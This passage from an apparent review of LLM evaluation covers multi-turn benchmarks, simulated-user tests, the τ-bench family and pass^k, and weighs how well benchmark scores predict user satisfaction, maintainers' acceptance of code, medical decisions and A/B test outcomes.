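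GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had access to all the pieces, chose which to reveal next, and reworded it to suit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so early wrong guesses carried no direct penalty. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations and found that errors in the simulation had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

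The study used 600 instructions from six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of long sets of documents. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a reworded version split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces sent over several messages. Models kept 95% of their original score when the pieces came in one message, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came over several messages, scores fell by an average of 39%, and every model lost between a third and a half of its score.

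In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble when the instruction was split into only two pieces. A two-turn test could therefore have found this problem if the second turn had supplied a missing requirement, so stopping after two turns is not MT-Bench's main limitation.

### Lower ability or lower consistency

Laban and Hayashi separated the drop into lost ability and increased unreliability. For each instruction, they measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions across turns lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They concluded that the drop comes mostly from models becoming less consistent rather than less able.

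That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks score each answer either 100 or 0. A model that solves a problem in eight of ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, as does one that solves it in two. Accuracy could therefore fall from 80% to 20% without any measured loss of ability. The result does show that models can often solve the split version on some attempts, so they probably aren't missing the knowledge, but a user who tries only once should expect the average score.

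Simple remedies helped only partly. Even with all randomness settings at zero, GPT-4o's best and worst runs on split instructions still differed by about 30 points. Restating every requirement in a final message raised its average from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when given complete instructions at once. Developers can't know in advance which message will be a user's last, and restating everything at each turn raised the average only to 65%.

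Laban and Hayashi suggest that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of those earlier answers by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores on tool calls rose by 22 points and scores on code fell by 13, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. Deleting the model's earlier replies in a product could therefore do more harm than good.

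### Results on newer models

The drop has shrunk somewhat, mostly in coding. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the instructions with eight models, and average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. That average includes two small, older models. Setting their results for GPT-5.6 Luna beside the 2025 results for GPT-4.1 gives a better idea of progress:

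| Task | GPT-4.1, complete | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-5.6 Luna, complete | GPT-5.6 Luna, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97% | 73% | 96% | 93% |
| Maths | 92% | 71% | 95% | 77% |
| Database queries | 93% | 46% | 94% | 43% |
| Tool calls | 95% | 63% | 87% | 41% |

Luna's performance on code barely dropped, but it did no better than GPT-4.1 on database queries and did worse on tool calls. However, Luna's test was stricter, because Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply, while the 2025 study accepted a correct answer at any point in the conversation.

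The size of the drop also varies a lot with the setup, so a single figure means little without the list of tasks. Luna lost about 30 points on average across these four tasks, judging by Chen and colleagues' figures. Li, Li and colleagues, who also scored only the last reply, found a loss of 13.7 points for the same model across all six tasks, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. One reason for Luna's smaller loss is that their average includes captions and summaries, on which models in the 2025 study scored low even with complete instructions and so had fewer points to lose.

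*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models misread what users want, and that larger models alone won't solve this. Progress in coding suggests otherwise, at least for tasks that developers train on heavily. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training aimed at the problem closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths in small open models. Chen and colleagues raised Gemma 4's accuracy on split tool calls from 40% to 85% with ordinary fine-tuning on similar conversations. Some of that gain may come from learning the required format, because the tool-call checker rejects some correct calls over formatting errors.

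### Users who change their minds

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had a simulated user correct earlier details and switch to a related task, as well as reveal the instruction in parts. Each kind of change happened twice, in conversations of up to seven turns. The conversations ended with the original problem, so the original answer key still applied. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school maths, from 65% to 57% on web research, and from 86% to 80% on software bugs (a difference of three tasks out of 50).

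Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on the software bugs. GPT 5.1 scored 72% on the same bugs when it was given the whole task at once, but in conversation it easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on reading files. A product with a different limit could get a very different result.

Chen and colleagues tested how models handle changes that the user proposes and then rejects. For example, a customer buying four bags suggests two, then decides to keep four. The correct total is the same as if the customer had never mentioned two. Accuracy across the eight models was 47.4% after a rejected change, compared with 55.4% without one. It was 49.9% when the user accepted the change. Rejected details appeared in about 60% of the new errors. In a test of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, so a booking assistant could have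 serious trouble with a customer who thinks aloud.

### MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge

Some longer tests don't simulate a user. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) has 1,388 dialogues with an average of three turns each, covering 13 kinds of task. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest grade becomes the score for the whole dialogue. A dialogue graded 9, 9 and 3 therefore scores 3, although its average is 7. Using the lowest grade makes sense if one bad reply ruins a conversation, but it makes the score sensitive to a single mistake by the judge. Scores for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to be public.

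MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, gives the model a prewritten conversation and asks only for the next reply. It tests whether the model follows an instruction from the first message, recalls facts about the user, edits successive versions of a text, and stays consistent with earlier replies. Language models drafted the conversations, and people edited them. According to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, the team kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed. This selection makes the test hard but biases it against those six models.

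Each conversation comes with a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. With these questions, LLM judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time. When the judges read the whole conversation without such a question, they agreed 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They probably passed many replies that people failed. MT-Bench's judge also reads the whole conversation without a specific question to answer, so it may miss the same kinds of failure.

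*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model at launch scored 41.4%, although leading models had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn tests. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel, in *MultiChallenge Update*, announced a new judge and corrections to 54 tasks, and wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling. Scale's leaderboard has since added Muse Spark at 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%, and all three share first place because their margins of error are so wide. Editing successive versions was the hardest category in the March results, averaging about 38.5%, so a company building a writing assistant should look at that category separately.

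### The τ-bench family

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a model as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The model has a policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders. A second language model plays a customer with a goal. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state, so an agent that is polite but refunds the wrong item fails. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks.

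*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom version in which the customer also has tools, as in real technical support, and the agent must explain to the customer how to use them. Sierra, the company behind the tests, has since added tasks that involve searching for information and speaking aloud.

Scores now depend greatly on the version, so a developer who cites only "τ-bench" could mean any of several results. Claude Opus 4.6 leads LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page with 99.3%, so the telecom tasks are close to saturated. Claude Fable 5 led the airline tasks with 80.2% in October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 at 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on the newer banking tasks.

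Faulty tasks make the scores harder to interpret. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra has corrected many tasks after outside audits, but *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that some invalid ones remain.

### Success on every attempt

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k attempts. For T tasks, where p_i is the chance of success on task i in one attempt:

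$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^k$$

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), if the attempts are independent. In 2024, GPT-4o's chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at one of the retail tasks was below 25% on average.

An agent that averages 90% on one attempt would succeed in all of eight attempts 43% of the time if every task were equally difficult. If it always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, the figure would stay at 90% however often it tried. Real agents fall between these extremes. On CAR-bench, another test of agents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67% on one attempt and 58% when all three attempts had to succeed, while GPT-5.2 averaged 68% and 53%. Both would have scored about 30% over three attempts if every task had been equally difficult, so their failures must cluster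 on particular tasks, Claude's more than GPT-5.2's.

Most customers ask once, so the one-attempt score better estimates how many get help. The repeated score is more useful for judging whether a company can plan around the failures. A company can send group bookings to its staff if the agent always fails on them, but if the agent fails on a random tenth of all requests, nobody knows in advance which ones need checking.

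### Simulated users compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of real and simulated users. In it, 451 people and 31 simulated users played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the simulated users made the tasks easier than people did.

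The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more complete information. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address and order number at once. Being bad at asking for missing details would hardly hurt an agent's results with the simulated customer. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved but it resembled people less overall.

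Changing the simulator can also change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that scores on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by up to nine percentage points between simulators. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company whose customers speak those varieties has more reason to test with people.

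Zhou and colleagues' participants also often disagreed with the automatic score. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The participants weren't necessarily right. A customer may be happy with a refund that breaks company policy, and the database check is meant to catch such errors. But some answer keys were wrong, and a customer who got the right outcome only after a lot of effort may not come back.

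Because only one agent talked to people, the study can't show whether people and simulated users would rank agents differently. The ranking would stay the same if easy simulated customers raised every agent's score by about 10 points, but it would change if they mostly helped agents that never ask questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

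### Whether the rankings differ from single-turn rankings

The 2025 results only partly support the warning in several papers that single-turn rankings don't carry over to conversation. Thirteen of the models Laban and Hayashi tested have scores on all six tasks. Their rankings by average score on complete instructions and on split ones have a Spearman correlation of 0.95. As with Arena-Hard, the correlation is this high partly because the models vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with complete instructions and third with split ones, behind GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

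For tool calls alone, the correlation across all 15 models is only 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from third place to twelfth, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from seventh to second. A multi-turn test is therefore much more useful to a team building an agent than to one that only wants to separate strong chat models from weak ones.

A model's lead can also shrink without changing the order. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4o by 17 points on the first question and by 8.8 on the third. The order did change in *SCB* (2026), which uses spoken problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model scored 85% on complete problems and 55% on split ones, while GPT-4o Realtime went from 70% to 76.6%. These comparisons use the same tasks in both forms, so they don't directly show how well an Arena-Hard ranking would predict a multi-turn one.

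Nobody seems to have published a check of these tests against live outcomes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) comes closest. It sorted failures from anonymised production conversations into six types, built test conversations around them, and measured how many failures in a separate set of real conversations fitted the six types. This is good evidence that the test covers problems users have. To find out whether a higher score means fewer of those problems, a company would have to run several models in its product and compare their failure rates with their scores.

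## Benchmark scores compared with user ratings and real work

Most tests of MT-Bench and Arena-Hard compare them with people's votes on individual answers. Researchers have checked some other benchmarks against measures closer to real use, such as user satisfaction, medical decisions and reviews of finished code. Those results give some idea of how well benchmark scores predict other outcomes, but they don't establish whether scores on chat benchmarks do.

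### How many benchmarks predict real performance

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the benchmarks that predict production outcomes. LXT, a company that sells data labelling and model evaluation, claims in a guide that only four of 15 major benchmarks do so reliably, but it cites no study and doesn't list the four. The guide also recommends MT-Bench for testing customer support assistants, although MT-Bench isn't one of the 15.

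*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software in which AI systems tested well but disappointed in use. The cases show that this happens in many fields, but not how often, because the collection includes no successes. Some cases don't involve language models, including one about a hospital system that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal tests.

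Five studies are more useful for a count because each compares scores with a specific outside measure. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used the preferences of paid raters. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) used tasks that should need the same common sense as the benchmarks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code that had passed an automatic test. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), researchers rated a tool that had done well in automatic tests. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the fifth, a randomised study by Bean et al. (2026) of members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions.

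| Study | Benchmarks tested | Outside measure | Models | Did scores track the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 160 | Paid raters' preferences | 4 | Yes, for most benchmarks |
| Gevers and Daelemans | 4, plus a revised version of each | Eight other tests | 23 | Consistently on only two of the eight |
| METR | 1 (SWE-bench Verified) | Maintainers' reviews | 5 | Partly; scores were about 24 points too high |
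| Medical study | Models' own results on ten scenarios | Decisions by 1,298 people | 3 | No |
| Balepur and colleagues | 16 automatic measures | Ratings by 21 researchers | 1 tool | No; the measures missed nine common faults |

None of the five studies shows that a mainstream benchmark closely predicts how well people do real work with a model. But this is mostly because only METR's study and the medical study come close to testing it.

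### Benchmarks compared with each other

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, which can look like evidence that they measure something useful. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was only slightly higher for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for two of different kinds (0.68).

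The likely reason is that newer models, trained with more computing power, do better at almost everything. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.85 with a model's release date and have nothing else in common, they still correlate with each other at about 0.72 (0.85²). The agreement therefore shows that benchmarks share some underlying factor, which could be general ability but could also include developers tuning models for the same kinds of test. Correlations between benchmarks include no user data, so they can't show whether this factor matters to users.

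ghzhang233 (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, reports what looks like much weaker agreement, an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The post treats this as a problem for anyone choosing a model, while Epoch AI describes its own result as a high degree of agreement. The two results are in fact almost the same. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a tau of about 0.54. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order.

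*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

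This could save a developer a lot of testing, but half the predictions miss by more than 3.9 points, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. It also predicts only other benchmark scores. If none of the 133 benchmarks measures whether a customer can follow the answer, for example, even perfect predictions of their scores wouldn't help a developer judge that.

### Benchmarks compared with paid raters

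Schaeffer and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had raters compare answers from four Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5. At least three people judged each comparison, across about 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. The researchers then checked whether the models that raters preferred also scored higher on 160 standard benchmarks, which included MMLU but not MT-Bench or Arena-Hard.

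Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. The main exceptions were safety prompts and attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, where raters gave lower ratings to models with higher benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety measures are poor. Scores also had little relation to ratings on open questions and on language help, such as making a sentence friendlier. This matters for chat products because people often ask them for this kind of help.

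The study's main weakness is that it has only four models. There are 24 ways to rank four models, and four of them have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking. If all 160 benchmarks ranked the models at random, about 27 would still reach 0.8.

Model size, unlike chance, can explain why most of the benchmarks correlated with the ratings. The four models have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and had very similar training. If raters usually prefer the larger model, any test on which larger models do better will appear to predict the ratings. Developers more often choose between similarly capable models from rival companies, and the study includes no such pair.

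Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were mostly close, but the formula had about 150 inputs and was fitted to only three models, so it could easily fail on a different family of models. The researchers warn against overinterpreting the result.

Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models from six families on four popular common-sense benchmarks and eight smaller tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. They asked whether the common-sense scores improved on predictions of task performance made from model size and three unrelated benchmarks. The scores helped most consistently in predicting how well models identify false beliefs and judge whether a described series of events is physically possible. They were of little use for predicting how well models recognise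 sarcasm.

Some of the weak results may be noise, because the smallest task had only 31 questions. Still, a benchmark's subject was a poor guide to what it predicted. A test of social reasoning, for example, wasn't reliably better than the others at predicting social tasks.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested revised versions of the four benchmarks, with questions removed or reworded to address known problems. These predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the originals. Cleaning up test questions makes scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily make the test more like the work.

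### Users' satisfaction

Users' ratings of a chat assistant reflect more than its answers. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025 and received 388 responses, largely from Reddit and professional networks. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically tied on satisfaction, although the researchers say the three differed greatly in benchmark performance.

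The tie is weak evidence that users were equally satisfied, because only about 45 people evaluated Claude and about 40 DeepSeek. If ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the survey's significance test would usually miss a real difference of half a point. People could also choose which assistants to use, and those who disliked one may have stopped using it before the survey.

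Respondents tended to choose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers and DeepSeek because someone had recommended it. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than people who had come to it from a competitor. Both groups were rating the same product, so no benchmark of the model could explain the difference. Even a perfect test of answer quality would therefore only partly predict satisfaction.

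Asking people about individual outputs removes some of these influences. Balepur and colleagues did this with a research tool that reads papers a user picks, infers a profile of the user's interests, proposes ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. In automatic tests with simulated users, the tool came first or second on four of five measures of report quality. Then 21 computer science researchers each used it for 90 minutes.

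Users were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Among the other 27%, Balepur and colleagues found nine common faults that their automatic measures had missed. For example, some proposals narrowed the question too much, and some profiles treated a detail from one paper as true of all the user's work.

The team then tested whether LLM judges could find these faults when told what to look for. Four judges received a description of each fault, six examples, and the same context as the user, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. The test had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than this baseline.

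The data covered nine faults, with few examples of each, so the test could have missed a modest amount of skill. Balepur and colleagues also note that a judge trained on more user feedback might do better. But their judges already had more help than most, including a definition of the problem.

An early trial of the tool had also shown a gap between the judge and users. In the simulated tests, the judge preferred personalised proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. The five people in the trial liked the two kinds of proposal about equally, although all five preferred the personalised reports. The trial was very small and used an earlier version of the tool, but a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have expected users to show a much clearer preference for the personalised proposals.

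### Medical decisions with a chatbot

A model can give the right answer in a test and still fail to help the person using it. Bean et al. asked 1,298 members of the public to identify relevant conditions and decide what to do in ten medical scenarios. Three language models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people who used these models were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate course of action, and worse at identifying the conditions.

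According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A typical medical benchmark avoids both problems because the question includes every fact the model needs, and whoever marks the answer doesn't have to understand or act on it.

Even experts may not benefit from using a capable model. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh et al. in which 50 doctors worked with either a language model or conventional resources. The model did well alone, but access to it didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit.

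These studies show that a model can score highly on a benchmark and still bring users no measurable benefit. They don't show that benchmarks rank medical models wrongly, because three models are too few to compare rankings. The scenarios were also invented, so nobody's health depended on the decision. Newer models may be better at asking patients for missing details, but an ordinary exam score wouldn't reflect that improvement.

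Many medical benchmarks also lack more basic checks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 of them and found that 57% reported results from a single run. Only 4% reported statistics on internal consistency, which show whether a test's questions measure the same thing.

### Code that passed SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified should be easier to connect with real work, because its 500 tasks come from actual problems in open-source software. A model gets the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, and a program then tests it. But Reiter (*Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real world utility*, January 2025) knew of no data on whether a good score meant that a model would be useful in practice. Software development also involves much more than fixing isolated bugs.

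For a study published in March 2026, the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which fixes were human-written.

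The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than on the benchmark. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that somewhat under 60% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests, and that the maintainers would have accepted just over 20% of all attempts, or about a third after the adjustment.

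Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

METR's results also suggest that a rise in score is a poor guide to the size of an improvement. These are the numbers of fixes that passed the automatic tests, out of 95 tasks:

| Model | Fixes that passed | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
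| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable fixes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable fixes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

Claude Opus 4 passed nine more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers benefited little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better. From the scores alone, the first upgrade would have seemed to matter more. The numbers are small, and another set of tasks could change them, but they are direct evidence on whether a gain in score predicts a gain in the product.

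METR also estimated that the maintainers' measure was improving about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. It rightly treats this as weak evidence, since the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

The strongest objection to the study is that the models had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, and a model could probably fix many of the style problems if someone pointed them out. METR agrees, and doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The result therefore applies best to products in which a model works alone. Models have also improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer models.

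A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 changes that maintainers had accepted, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Nearly half changed how the software handled inputs that their tests didn't cover. The maintainers in METR's study couldn't run the usual automatic checks, so they may have missed similar faults.

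Stricter automatic tests catch some of these problems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and examined 100 AI-written fixes that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. But the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the original human fix, so they could reject valid solutions.

Overly strict tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular change, not every acceptable way to solve the problem. This problem was rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed some fixes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks.

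Epoch AI defends SWE-bench Verified as realistic and estimates that only 5% to 10% of its tasks are flawed. This is compatible with METR's result, because code can pass a sound task's tests and still need changes before a maintainer would accept it. Arena-Hard's coding prompts are further from real work, since the judge reads the code without running it. If SWE-bench Verified overstates how much code is usable even though it runs the code, Arena-Hard is unlikely to be a better guide to usability.

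### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths benchmark has low construct validity if models can pass by recognising familiar questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of papers |
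|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% includes papers that only argued that their design reflects what users want. The 31.2%, or about 139 papers, that made a comparison with a more realistic setting is more relevant to production performance. But these comparisons may reveal differences as well as similarities, so the figure doesn't mean that 139 benchmarks predict real use.

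The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.52. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and later benchmarks may have better evidence.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores. Social scientists usually do this with factor models, which explain many test results by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply factor models to language models, they tend to find one dominant ability that mostly reflects the language model's size. Computer scientists often predict scores from size or computing power, but their methods don't account for errors in the scores.

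Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences a language model's abilities, the abilities influence its scores, and each score also contains some error. Kearns fitted this combined model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It fitted the data better than the factor models and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the size-based method.

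This approach could help with the problem in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, where model size could explain almost everything. However, Kearns checked the estimates against other benchmarks, and a version that predicted customers' outcomes would need data from customers.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by how well their position on one set of tasks predicts their position on other tasks, instead of by average score. This would reward agents whose results carry over to new work. The paper includes a plan for a pilot study, so it is not yet known whether the method works.

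### The case for broad scores

Benchmarks can still distinguish strong models from weak ones. Their agreement with one another is hard to explain unless models differ in some general ability that should also help with many real tasks. Paid raters mostly preferred the models with higher scores, and METR's maintainers accepted more fixes from newer, higher-scoring models than from the oldest one. METR says it isn't arguing against using benchmarks to compare models.

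Almost any benchmark is enough for a company to choose correctly between a small model from 2023 and a leading one from 2026. General ability is correlated with model size and release date, but that matters little for this choice because the company doesn't need to know why the newer model is better.

Benchmarks are less reliable at predicting which of two models is more useful when their scores are close. Suppose benchmark scores and usefulness both follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.7. If two models' scores are three standard deviations apart, the higher-scoring one has a 98% chance of being more useful. If they are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, that chance is 56%.

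The argument is also weaker when a product needs something that doesn't improve with general ability. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, the higher-scoring models did worse on safety prompts, so even a large gap in scores could have misled a company making a homework helper for children. The best model in a correct ranking may also not be good enough. All three models in the medical study did well on their own, but their users made no better decisions than people without them.

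## Offline scores compared with A/B tests in live products

A company that changes the model or prompt behind a product can score the new version offline, then A/B test it on users. After many launches, it can check whether the changes that raised the score most also did best in the A/B tests. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, so the evidence comes from other benchmarks and from companies' own tests.

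### Why agreement with people is not enough

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) that before a team can release a change based on an offline score, it needs a record of how changes in score related to changes in outcome across many similar launches. Evidence that a judge agrees with people, or that a benchmark ranks models as people do, can't replace that record because it includes no data on launches or their outcomes.

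Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A blood marker can correlate closely with survival among patients even though drugs that improve the marker don't help anyone live longer. To find out whether effects on the marker predict effects on survival, researchers have to compare many drug trials. Schultzberg treats each launch as a trial and uses the medical term for this relationship between effects, trial-level surrogacy.

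Suppose a customer support assistant is scored by a judge that always agrees with people about which reply is more thorough. One update adds missing steps to the replies, and more customers solve their problems. Another adds background that customers don't read, and fewer solve their problems. The judge is right to score both updates higher, but the scores can't show which one to release. Schultzberg proves that this can happen even when the score fully accounts for a change's effect on users within each launch. If a higher score helps users in half the launches and hurts them in the other half, the size of the gain doesn't help predict how the next launch will affect them.

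Past launches also have to resemble the next one. Suppose a team's prompt edits tend to lower both the score and the outcome, while its model upgrades tend to raise both. Pooling them will show a relationship between score and outcome even if, among the prompt edits alone, a better score didn't predict a better outcome. Schultzberg constructs two such groups that each have a correlation of zero but a squared correlation of 0.81 when combined. Comparing a benchmark with Chatbot Arena is an extreme case of this pooling because the models differ widely in ability. A developer may then rely on the result to judge a small change to one product.

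### How noise hides a relationship

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that scores can account for. In Schultzberg's main example, a support team has records of 200 launches, and the true squared correlation is 0.6. But the team sees only estimates. The true effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The true effects on the share of customers whose problem is solved have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3. The squared correlation that the team observes is then:

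$$0.6 \times \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} \times \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

A team that accepted the correlation of 0.24 without correcting for noise would badly underrate its offline test. To correct it, the team can subtract the known noise from the observed variation before calculating the correlation. In simulations of 200 launches with a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected correlation averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The corrected correlation was still typically off by about 0.17, so even 200 launches give only a rough estimate.

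The corrected figure can be far too high in two common situations. In the first, a company calculates the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, so a lucky sample raises both. If the errors in the two have a correlation of 0.3, a true value of 0.6 appears as 0.86. In the second, the company keeps records only of changes that passed an offline check. The remaining scores vary so little that subtracting the noise can leave almost no variation, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the estimate reaches 1 when the true value is 0.6. Many companies probably have records like this, since they have little reason to run an A/B test on a change that looked bad offline.

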